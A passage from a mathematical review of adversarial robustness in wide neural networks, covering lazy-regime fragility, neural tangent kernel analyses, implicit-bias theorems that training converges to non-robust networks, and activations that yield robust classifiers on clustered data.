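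$$d^{2.4}\ \le\ m\ \le\ C\exp\big(d^{0.24}\big).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-p$, one step of length of order $1/\sqrt d$ along the input gradient flips the sign of every lazy network's output at the given input.

As in the proof for random networks, the output is of order 1 and the gradient is much larger, of order $\sqrt d$. This proof must also bound the effect of moving the weights. Each neuron's term changes by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, and the sum over $m$ neurons is divided by $\sqrt m$, so the output changes by at most $C_0$. The proof cannot allow more movement per neuron, because this bound would then grow with the width.

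The gradient starts with a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. Moving the weights of the active neurons changes it by at most $C_0$, but some neurons also switch on or off. A neuron can switch only if $w_r\cdot x$ starts within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero, so at most about $C_0\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons can switch. Their weight vectors have length $\sqrt d$ and nearly random directions, so the switches change the gradient by about $\sqrt{C_0d/\sqrt m}$, plus a term of order $C_0$. Both are small compared with $\sqrt d$ in a wide network. The width condition comes from a later step, which shows that the gradient stays steady as the input moves along the attacker's path and the weights vary.

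With the constants set to 1, a network's width can satisfy both limits only when $d$ is at least about 3 million, the number of values in a colour photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. For MNIST, the lower limit is 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141. The theorem therefore applies in very high dimensions, like the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues.

Corollary 3.2 turns the statement about one input into a statement about error rates. If the attack fails on each input with probability at most $p$, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is also at most $p$. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 10% with probability at most $10p$. So with probability at least $1-10p$, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. (When the sign flips within the ball, one of the two answers must be wrong.)

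Wang and colleagues present this as a bound on robust test error, but it also bounds robust training error, because the corollary allows any distribution on the sphere, including the one that gives equal weight to the $n$ training examples. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, so adversarial training doesn't help if the weights stay this close to their initial values.

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the sign of the output unchanged, so the result extends to a cone of networks, some of them far from initialisation. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, object that real inputs do not lie on the unit sphere. The objection is weak for this network because it has no bias terms, so rescaling an input doesn't change the sign of the output either.

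### Zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to vary $d$ between 25 and 784, and used ordinary training on networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They stopped training as soon as any neuron had moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network still reached a test error below 1%.

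For each test image, they then found the shortest step along the gradient that changed the network's answer. The length of this step relative to the norm of the input shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted. Networks were harder to fool when their weights were allowed to move further during training.

A second set of experiments used adversarial training with PGD on images rescaled to length 1. After each update, a projection kept every neuron within the permitted distance of its initial position. At width 1,000 and $C_0=10$, the networks resisted attacks with a radius below about $5/\sqrt d$, and robust test accuracy dropped to zero just above it. Wang and colleagues also varied the permitted distance, with $d=784$ and the attack radius fixed at 0.2. Robust accuracy collapsed when neurons had to stay well within $25/\sqrt m$ of their initial positions. When neurons could move slightly farther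 than $25/\sqrt m$, training produced networks that resisted PGD completely.

These networks are not close to the limit the proof describes. At width 1,000 and $C_0=10$, about a quarter of the neurons start near enough to zero to switch, and at $25/\sqrt m$ 57% do. The radius $5/\sqrt d$ is also large for full-size digits, at 18% of the input's norm, compared with a median of 2.4% for a random network. The dependence on $d$ matches the theory, but training has made these networks several times harder to fool than random ones.

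Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, but their results are also consistent with staying in it. The threshold is a constant divided by $\sqrt m$, and the definition of "lazy" permits any constant. If every neuron stays within $25/\sqrt m$ of its start, the total movement is at most 25, however wide the network is. The experiment therefore suggests that, for these two digits, robust networks exist at a fixed total distance from the start, as the theory of Gao and colleagues requires.

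### Is the 2019 assumption false?

Wang and colleagues accept that their result does not formally contradict Assumption 5.2, that the tangent kernel's function space contains a robust classifier. But they write that the assumption may be incorrect if certain differences between the settings are unimportant, such as whether the activations are smooth and whether the output weights are independent or come in cancelling pairs. The comparison below, derived from the formulas in the papers, shows that the cancelling pairs are important.

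Start with an ordinary random network $f_0$ and move its weights by a total distance of at most $R$. For ReLU and inputs of length 1, the output changes by at most $R$ at every input:

$$f(W,x)=f_0(x)+g(x),\qquad |g(x)|\ \le\ \frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m\|w_r-w_{r,0}\|\ \le\ R .$$

Suppose the trained network gives a positive output. An attacker can ignore $g$ and push $f_0$ below $-R$, which makes the sum negative whatever training has added. Since $f_0$ is nearly linear over short distances and has a gradient of length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, this takes a step of about

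$$\frac{|f_0(x)|+R}{\sqrt{d/2}} .$$

Because the attacker needs to know only the starting weights, a network that resists attacks of radius $\rho$ must have moved by at least about $\rho\sqrt{d/2}-|f_0(x)|$. For an $\ell_2$ radius of 6% of the input's norm and $|f_0(x)|=0.7$, a typical value, this minimum is about 2 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 16 for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph. In the experiment with zeros and ones it would be 3.3, well below the 25 that the networks needed.

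So near an ordinary random start, $R$ cannot stay fixed as the dimension grows. This doesn't refute the assumption, because $R$ may depend on the data and hence on the dimension. The argument also fails for the two-layer network that Gao and colleagues analyse, because its antisymmetric start makes $f_0$ zero everywhere, so the attacker cannot change it. The proof by Wang and colleagues fails for this start too, because it bounds the trained network's gradient from below by the initial gradient minus the change during training, and the initial gradient is zero.

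An example shows that their conclusion can be false in this case. Choose a vector $v$ of length 1. Move each neuron by $a_rcv/\sqrt m$ and its twin by the same amount in the opposite direction, where $c$ is a positive constant. With $t=c\,(v\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, the contribution of one pair is proportional to

$$a_r\big(\sigma(w_r\cdot x+a_rt)-\sigma(w_r\cdot x-a_rt)\big).$$

If $\sigma$ is increasing, this has the same sign as $t$ for any $a_r$ and $w_r$. With ReLU, some pairs contribute zero, but none contributes the wrong sign. The whole network therefore classifies every input as the linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(v\cdot x)$ does, and an attacker must move the input by at least $|v\cdot x|$ to change its classification, even though each neuron has moved only $c/\sqrt m$. If a linear classifier separates the data with a margin of 0.2, this lazy network is robust up to a radius of 0.2 in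 any dimension.

A more general bound holds for smooth activations with bounded slope. Once the width is at least of order $d$, every network within $R$ of an antisymmetric start has an input gradient of at most order $R$. An input with output $\pm1$ is then safe up to a radius of order $1/R$, with no factor of $\sqrt d$ to shrink it. This removes the reason Wang and colleagues gave for doubting Assumption 5.2, though it doesn't prove the assumption.

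The other differences between the settings do not explain the conflict. The bound on $g$ holds whether the limit applies to each neuron's movement or to the total movement. The upper limit on width also matters little. Although the exponential width in Gao and colleagues' Corollary C.1 is far above that limit, Montanari and Wu showed that random networks remain fragile at any width.

Zhang and colleagues start from independent, unpaired random weights. They avoid the problem by making the weights small, which shrinks the starting function and its gradient by a factor of $m^{1/3}$ but still lets training change the output by as much as $R$. With $m=d^3$, the order of width they require, the starting gradient for MNIST has length 0.025 instead of 19.8. An attacker who relied on the random start would need a step longer than the input. In Wang and colleagues' units, each neuron may move $R/m^{1/6}$,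 which is $m^{1/3}$ times as far as $R/\sqrt m$.

| | Independent start, two layers | Twin neurons, two layers | Small output weights, two layers | Independent start, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output before training | $0.7$ | $0$ | $m^{-1/3}$ | $1.4$ |
| Input gradient before training | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | $0$ | $m^{-1/3}\sqrt{d/2}$ | $\sqrt{2d}$ |
| Permitted movement | $C_0/\sqrt m$ per neuron | $R$ in total | $R/m^{2/3}$ per neuron | $R/\sqrt m$ per layer |
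| Largest change in output | $C_0$ | order $R$ | $R$ | order $R$ at fixed depth |

### The deep network has no cancelling twins

The last column is the network of Gao and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, whose weights all start from independent normal draws. Wang and colleagues' objection still applies here. Their theorem covers only two layers, and they leave deeper networks as an open question. But the simpler argument with $f_0$ and $g$ needs only that a short step can change the random function's output a lot, and that training within $B(R)$ changes the output by a bounded amount. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the one-step attack works on random ReLU networks of fixed depth, and Gao and colleagues' own gradient bounds limit the change from training.

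For a fixed radius $\rho$, the ball $B(R)$ can then contain a robust network only if $R$ grows at least in proportion to $\rho\sqrt d$. Because the width in Theorem 4.1 grows as $R^9$, the width would have to grow at least as fast as $d^{4.5}$, although $d$ appears explicitly in the theorem only as $d^2$.

Theorem 4.1 still holds for smaller $R$, but it guarantees little. Suppose every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 0.9. With the logistic loss, any example that the attacker can flip contributes at least $\ln2$, so the lowest robust loss in the ball is at least 0.62. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69, so adversarial training could meet the theorem's guarantee while learning almost nothing.

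Gao and colleagues justify studying two-layer networks by noting that deep networks contain them. That is enough for questions about what deep networks can represent with some choice of weights, but it doesn't show that a robust network lies near an independent random initialisation. Subtracting two identical copies of the deep network would cancel the random function it computes at initialisation, but Theorem 4.1 does not use this construction.

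### The kernel's own solution is fragile too

Cancelling the random function removes one source of fragility, but ordinary training adds another. After long training with the square loss, an infinitely wide network computes on average over its random starts

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad c=K(X,X)^{-1}y,$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The random function $f_0$ has averaged out.

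Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked this formula directly with an FGSM step, using its gradient or the corresponding gradient from earlier in training. To test whether the resulting images also fooled real networks, they trained wide two-layer networks with a small step size on tasks from MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients closely matched the networks' throughout training, and images made with the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as direct attacks did, eventually to 0%. The attack requires the architecture and the training data but not the weights.

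Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's prediction into components, one for each eigenvector of $K(X,X)$. A component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ approaches its final size at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, so gradient descent learns the components with large eigenvalues first. They treated each component as a classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out images, with and without an FGSM attack. The components learned first were mostly robust. Many of those learned later predicted the label on clean images but lost their accuracy under attack.

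Tsilivis and Kempe tried keeping only the robust components of a solution, but could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. Their test has limited bearing on Assumption 5.2, because deleting components from one solution can produce only a tiny part of the functions in the kernel's function space.

The bound on the gradient near an antisymmetric start is consistent with these failures, because fitting many examples can require a large $R$. For instance, if $n$ inputs were exactly perpendicular, the two-layer ReLU kernel matrix would be half the identity, and the weights would have to move a distance of $\sqrt{2n}$ to fit labels of $\pm1$. For 10,000 examples that distance is about 141, so the bound guarantees safety only within a tiny radius.

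### Adversarial training as a change of speed

Fu and Wang model how adversarial training acts on a network in the near-start regime. They replace the fixed perturbation radius with a search that follows the gradient for a time $S$ at a rate $\eta_i$, chosen separately for each example. In the linearised model they also keep the input gradient at its starting value. With one output and the square loss, the error on example $i$ during the search obeys

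$$\frac{d}{ds}(f-y_i)=\eta_iG_i\,(f-y_i),\qquad G_i=\|\nabla_xf_0(x_i)\|^2,$$

so the attack multiplies the error by $e^{\eta_iG_iS}$. Training on the attacked example then has the same effect as training on the original one with a larger error. After training for a time $t$, the output is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\Big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The matrix $\Xi(t)$ is diagonal, with entries $\int_0^te^{\eta_i(\tau)G_iS}\,d\tau$. In ordinary training every entry would be $t$. The only effect of adversarial training in this model is that effective training time increases faster for some examples than for others.

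If the perturbations are small enough, the exponential term vanishes as $t$ grows, and both kinds of training end with the same function. Fu and Wang offer this as the explanation of robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on test images late in adversarial training. Stopping early preserves the uneven speeds and so keeps some of the robustness.

The explanation depends heavily on the model's simplifications. The speed of the search is proportional to the current error, so the attack weakens as the network fits an example, unless $\eta_i$ grows to compensate. PGD with sign steps does not weaken in this way. The linearised network also updates its weights along the tangent directions at the original inputs, whereas real adversarial training uses those at the attacked inputs. With an antisymmetric initialisation, $G_i$ is zero and the model predicts no difference between adversarial and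 ordinary training. Gao and colleagues' Corollary 5.1 shows that this prediction cannot hold in general, since adversarial training from such an initialisation can reach a low loss on attacked points that the ordinary solution would get wrong. The proof that a wide network follows its linearisation covers a fixed training time, while the explanation concerns the limit of infinite training time.

The experiments are more informative about the kernel's function space. Fu and Wang treated the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ as free parameters and tuned them on attacked validation images, a method they call Adv-NTK. Tuning changes how the kernel functions are combined, but not the kernel or its centres, which are the original training images. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, setting aside 2,000 for tuning in Adv-NTK, and ran PGD attacks with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives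 robust test accuracy at 8/255, where always predicting the same class would score 10%. The number after each architecture is the number of fully connected layers in the first three rows and of convolutional layers in the last two.

| | Adversarial training, finite network | Ordinary kernel solution | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
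| Fully connected, 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 10 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

For the smallest fully connected network, choosing a different function from the same space raised robust accuracy from 2.8% to 23.5%. Evidently, the kernel can represent much more robust functions than the one ordinary training finds. This accuracy is still far below the near-perfect robust fit that Assumption 5.2 requires, but the two are not directly comparable because the assumption concerns training examples and the table reports results on test images.

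The comparison with finite networks favours Adv-NTK. The deepest networks scored exactly 10% in all three repetitions, which suggests that adversarial training had left them giving the same answer for every input. Fu and Wang also acknowledge that Adv-NTK sometimes beats the final network from adversarial training but does not beat the best one found during it.

Depth has no consistent effect in these results. At 4/255, going from three to ten fully connected layers raised the ordinary kernel solution from 9.9% to 24.4%, and the convolutional kernels also improved. At 8/255, Adv-NTK got worse with depth for both architectures. *Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls width "the good", depth "the bad" and initialisation "the ugly" in its subtitle. The importance of initialisation fits the comparison of random and antisymmetric starts, but the kernel results suggest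 that the effect of depth also depends on how one selects the function.

### A kernel that turns and then settles

All these kernel calculations keep the kernel fixed, whereas the kernel of a practical network changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked it in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, under ordinary training and under PGD training at 8/255. They compared kernel matrices $K_s$ and $K_t$ from two points in training using

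$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_sK_t^\top)}{\|K_s\|_F\,\|K_t\|_F},$$

which is zero if the matrices differ only in scale. Both kinds of training rotated the kernel quickly at first. Adversarial training rotated it further, but after a few epochs (passes through the training data) the kernel nearly stopped changing. Under ordinary training it kept growing and ended with a norm orders of magnitude larger. A kernel with smaller entries lets a weight update at one image change the output at other images less.

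Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's weight in its 20 largest eigenvalues, the part of the spectrum where Tsilivis and Kempe had found the robust components of fixed kernels. These top components rotated substantially, so the network was learning new patterns as well as giving more weight to those it started with.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). According to Fu and Wang's summary, they found that the kernel of a finite network under adversarial training converges rapidly to one that encodes robust features. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues add that this kernel differs from the one that ordinary training produces, and that its eigenvectors are easier to interpret visually.

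Li and colleagues followed the process for longer, training the image classifier ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. They computed the kernel on 500 images after every epoch. On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed quickly at first, then hardly at all from about epoch 10 until epoch 100, when they lowered the learning rate. Their measure compares consecutive epochs, so it could miss slow drift. A rotation of 2 degrees per epoch gives a distance of only 0.0006, but could add up to a completely different kernel over 90 epochs. Tsilivis and Kempe compared distant epochs as well as consecutive ones, and found little rotation after the early phase.

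If the later phase is nearly linear, Gao and colleagues' convergence arguments might apply to it, with the settled kernel replacing the random one. Their theorems would still not explain the first few epochs, when the network acquires that kernel.

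## How ordinary training arrives at fragile networks

Ordinary training with the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, eventually leaves the near-start regime. The loss is positive at every finite output, so once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. In several settings, that direction gives a fragile network even though the network is wide enough to represent a robust one.

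### Margins in weight space and in input space

Most of these results concern two-layer networks with biases,

$$f(\theta,x)=\sum_{r=1}^m v_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, including the biases $b_r$ and the output weights $v_r$. Rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network does not change its answers, so only the direction of $\theta$ matters.

Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, proved where this direction ends up. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on their theorem. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that at some moment the loss is so low that the network must classify every training example correctly. Then the loss tends to zero, and the direction of $\theta$ converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

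$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta,x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The optimisation problem arises because each example contributes about $e^{-y_if}$ to the loss, so when the weights are large, the example with the smallest $y_if$ dominates. For a given norm of $\theta$, the loss is then lowest when the smallest $y_if$ is as large as possible. This is equivalent to finding the smallest norm at which every $y_if$ is at least 1. A stationary point of this problem satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum (the KKT conditions), but it may not even be a local minimum.

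For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, this bias is good for robustness. The distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i/\|w\|$, so the smallest-norm $w$ that satisfies $y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every example also has the largest robustness margin. In a network with a hidden layer, the norm of $\theta$ depends on the weights of all neurons, while the distance to the boundary depends on which neurons respond near a particular input, so maximising the margin relative to $\|\theta\|$ can conflict with maximising the robustness margin.

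Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training inputs $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the labels are $+1$. One network that fits the labels has one neuron per example, with $w_r=2x_r/d$, $b_r=-1$ and $v_r=y_r$. The input to each neuron's ReLU is 1 at its own example and $-1$ at all the others. An attacker has to move an example by $\sqrt d/2$ before any other neuron switches on.

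A second network uses $w_r=x_r/d$ and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training examples with smaller weights, but each example lies on the threshold of every other neuron, so the attacker can switch on all $d/2$ neurons of the opposite class at once, each by a small amount. Merging the neurons of each class into one, which their example does not do, gives a third network with even smaller weights. The table compares the three networks at $d=3{,}072$. Its norms are the smallest that can be reached by rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions, which leaves the function unchanged.

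| | Squared norm of all weights | Distance from an example to an output of zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 111 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2.83 | 1.00 |

The inputs have norm 55.4, so the robust network tolerates a change of 50% of that norm, and the network with the smallest weights tolerates a change of 1.8%.

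### One direction built from the training examples

Vardi and colleagues prove that the conflict extends beyond this example. Their $n$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. Let $p$ be the largest $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ between two different inputs. If $p\le cd$ for a constant $c$ below 1, some network of width $n$ classifies every example correctly, even after any perturbation of length up to $\tfrac{1-c}4\sqrt d$. The construction again uses one neuron per example.

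Gradient flow converges to something else. Suppose that

$$n\ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

and that each class has at least a fixed share of the examples. Then at every stationary point of the margin problem, a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big),$$

flips every training example, where $\eta$ is a suitable positive number. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example brings its output to $-1$ or below, and adding $z$ to a negative example brings its output to $+1$ or above.

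If $n$ is of order $d$ and the inner products stay bounded, the length of $z$ stays bounded while the inputs have length $\sqrt d$. For random inputs, $p$ is of order $\sqrt d\log d$, so the theorem allows only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. The length of $z$ is then of order $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithms.

The result holds for any width and any initialisation, as long as gradient flow fits the data. Each random network also has a single direction that fools it on nearly every input, but that direction depends on the network's weights. Here $z$ depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to on that set. This fits the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

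### Why the attack moves every neuron the right way

The proof starts from the stationarity conditions, which express each neuron's weights as a combination of training examples:

$$w_r=v_r\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ir}\,x_i,\qquad b_r=v_r\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ir}.$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and $\lambda_i$ is zero unless $y_if(\theta,x_i)=1$. The factor $s_{ir}$ is the slope of ReLU for neuron $r$ at $x_i$. It is 1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off, and a value from 0 to 1 if it is exactly at its threshold.

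Now take the inner product with $u=\sum_l y_lx_l$, the direction of the attack:

$$w_r\cdot u=v_r\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,s_{ir}\Big(d+\sum_{l\ne i}y_iy_l\,x_i\cdot x_l\Big).$$

The bracket is at least $d-np$, which is positive because of the limit on $n$. So $w_r\cdot u$ never has the opposite sign to $v_r$. When the attacker moves a positive example against $u$, the input to each neuron with $v_r>0$ falls or stays the same, and the input to each neuron with $v_r<0$ rises or stays the same.

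The neurons that push the output towards $-1$ may be off at this example, and raising the input of such a neuron has no effect until it reaches zero. The proof therefore splits the attack into two stages. The stationarity conditions limit how far below zero these inputs can be, and moving by $\frac{p+1}{d-np}\,u$ brings them all to at least zero. After that, any further increase in these inputs lowers the output. The total slope cannot be too small, because the same neurons have to produce an output of $-1$ or below on all the negative examples. A second stage of length $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a constant, therefore completes the attack.

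The constants matter at realistic sizes. If the classes are equal in size and the output weights are $\pm1$, as Vardi and colleagues also assume in their proof sketch, the argument gives a perturbation of at most about $9\sqrt{d/n}$. For 1,024 perpendicular inputs with $d=3{,}072$, a slightly sharper calculation gives 8.7, or 16% of the input's norm. For random inputs, $9\sqrt{d/n}$ is shorter than the input only if $n$ exceeds about 80, and the limit on $n$ allows that only when $d$ is well above 50,000.

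Their experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond the cases the theorem covers. They trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000 and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 31,600 at the largest $d$). At least 92% of the examples ended up with outputs within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, flipped the predictions for all of these examples, and its size hardly changed between network widths of 100 and 8,000. However, these networks were very close to the theoretical limit. Training continued until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, which required a steadily increasing learning rate.

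### Good generalisation, poor robustness

Nearly perpendicular examples are scarce in real datasets, and fragility on the training set does not imply fragility on new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both points by replacing each example with a cluster. The data come from $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$. Each input is a centre plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma_0\le1$ in each coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster share a label.

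With at least $k\ln^2d$ training examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies almost all new inputs correctly. This holds for any number of neurons, so overparameterisation does not harm ordinary accuracy. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length $O(\sqrt{d/k})$ along $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ flips the classification of almost all new inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$.

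Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with two simpler classifiers. The linear classifier with weights $\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ gives outputs of order 1 and has a gradient of length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its prediction too. Its output is sensitive to changes in every cluster's direction, although only one cluster is relevant to any input. A ReLU network could avoid this sensitivity to irrelevant clusters, but the trained one does not. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is more robust than either when the clusters are tight, because the attacker must then move an input about halfway to another cluster.

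As with the random-network theorems, the conditions require very high dimensions. At $d=3{,}072$, with exactly perpendicular centres and $\sigma_0=1/\sqrt d$, they allow at most nine clusters. With $\sigma_0=1$, even two clusters require $d$ to be about 1.4 million.

A theorem about the limit of infinite training could also miss an earlier phase in which the network is robust. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, rule out such a phase for a wide range of training times in a similar setting. They analyse gradient descent step by step from a small random start, with fixed output weights. After order $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size, every neuron that pushes the output towards $+1$ has weights close to a multiple of the average of the positive centres. The neurons that push it towards $-1$ do the same with the negative centres. This remains true until the number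 of steps is exponential in about $\sqrt k$. A network in this state is accurate on clean inputs but fails on almost all inputs under attacks of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, or about 10 billion for ten clusters, but the same pattern appeared in an experiment with ten clusters and $d=3{,}072$.

Li and colleagues prove that if the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier that resists attacks of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order. Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still fragile, so more detailed labels are not enough by themselves. Robustness again depends on which of the many good fits gradient descent selects.

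They tested this on CIFAR-10 by dividing its ten classes into two groups of five. Under PGD attacks, a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels stayed more accurate at telling the two groups apart than one trained only on the group labels. Neither network was trained on attacked images. The result was the same for MNIST digits grouped into even and odd.

### Directions the data never use

Fragility can also come from parts of the weights that training never changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, training changes the weights only within that subspace, and the perpendicular parts keep their random starting values. These parts have no effect on the network's output on the data, but an attacker can use them by moving an input off the subspace.

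Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks without biases whose $m$ hidden neurons have output weights fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The hidden neurons' input weights are initialised with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the data lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$. If a fraction $a$ of the neurons is active at an input, then with high probability the component of the input gradient perpendicular to this subspace has length at least $\sqrt{a\ell/2d}$, however long the network is trained.

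They report that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images varied only in those directions, $\ell$ would be 2,856, and with half the neurons on, the perpendicular gradient would have length at least 0.48. An untrained network's whole gradient has length about 0.7, so most of its sensitivity would survive training. However, the remaining 5% of the variance lies in the other directions and gives training some information about them.

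A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will flip the answer. Melamed and colleagues prove that moving the input in one direction perpendicular to the data flips it, but only when $\ell$ exceeds $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which limits the width to eight neurons in the CIFAR-10 example. The guaranteed perturbation is also long. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output towards the other class, its length can be up to 47 times the network's output, while the inputs have length 55. The gradient bound is therefore the more informative result at this size.

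Using smaller starting weights is a simple way to reduce this kind of fragility, because the perpendicular gradient is proportional to their size. Weight decay also helps by shrinking all weights slightly at each step, and nothing counteracts this shrinkage in directions where the data give no gradient. In three-layer networks trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, reducing the first layer's starting weights made attacks off the subspace much harder but hardly affected attacks within it.

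The margin theorem suggests why, since at a stationary point every neuron is a combination of training inputs and has no component perpendicular to their span. As the weights grow, the random component left from initialisation becomes a smaller share of them, so the fragility it causes is an effect of finite training. The averaging of clusters happens within the span and persists in the limit, so smaller initial weights cannot remove it.

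### An activation that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data and the ordinary two-class labels but change the activation. They replace each neuron's output $\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$ with

$$\frac{\sigma(w_r\cdot x)^q}{\|w_r\|^{q-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU and $q=1$ gives the ordinary network. For inputs of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{q-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w_r$. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point away from its own direction.

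The change matters most at the beginning of training. Neurons that start very small first change direction and only later grow. A neuron that pushes the output towards $+1$ turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it, and away from the negative ones. Each centre's weight is proportional to $\cos^{q-1}$ of its angle with the neuron.

Suppose a neuron lies between two perpendicular positive centres, 30° from the first. With $q=1$, both centres have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average at 45°. With $q=2$, the weighted sum points along the neuron, so the neuron does not turn. With $q=3$, the first centre has three times the weight of the second, so the neuron turns towards a direction 18° from the first centre. As it turns, the weights become more unequal, until the neuron points almost exactly at the first centre. This is why the robust behaviour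 requires $q>2$.

Min and Vidal compared the two classifiers they expected training to produce for data in $k$ clusters whose centres have length 1. The classifier based on class averages fails at a perturbation radius of about $1/\sqrt k$, and the one based on individual centres fails at about $\sqrt2/2$. For ten clusters, these radii are about 0.32 and 0.71. In 2024, Min and Vidal could only conjecture that training reaches these classifiers. Li and colleagues later proved the part about ReLU networks in a slightly different setting.

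*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) supplied the other half. A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, here a set of normally distributed clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. The centres are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an attacker with radius $\sqrt2/2$ can move many inputs to the boundary between two clusters, whatever the classifier. The paper proves that for $q>2$ and tight clusters, gradient flow on unattacked examples learns a classifier that withstands attacks with radii arbitrarily close to this limit. A robust network can therefore emerge without adversarial training when the architecture suits the data.

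The conditions are demanding. The proof assumes the squared loss, equal numbers of examples per cluster, and initial weights of order $\alpha^{8k}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters and $\alpha$ is the typical distance of an input from its cluster's centre. For ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$, that is $10^{-80}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The neurons must also start clearly closer to one centre than to any other, and random initial weights in high dimensions do not meet this condition. The guarantee covers a finite period of training, not the limit of infinite training time. In experiments, Min and Vidal still obtained robust classifiers from random initial weights.

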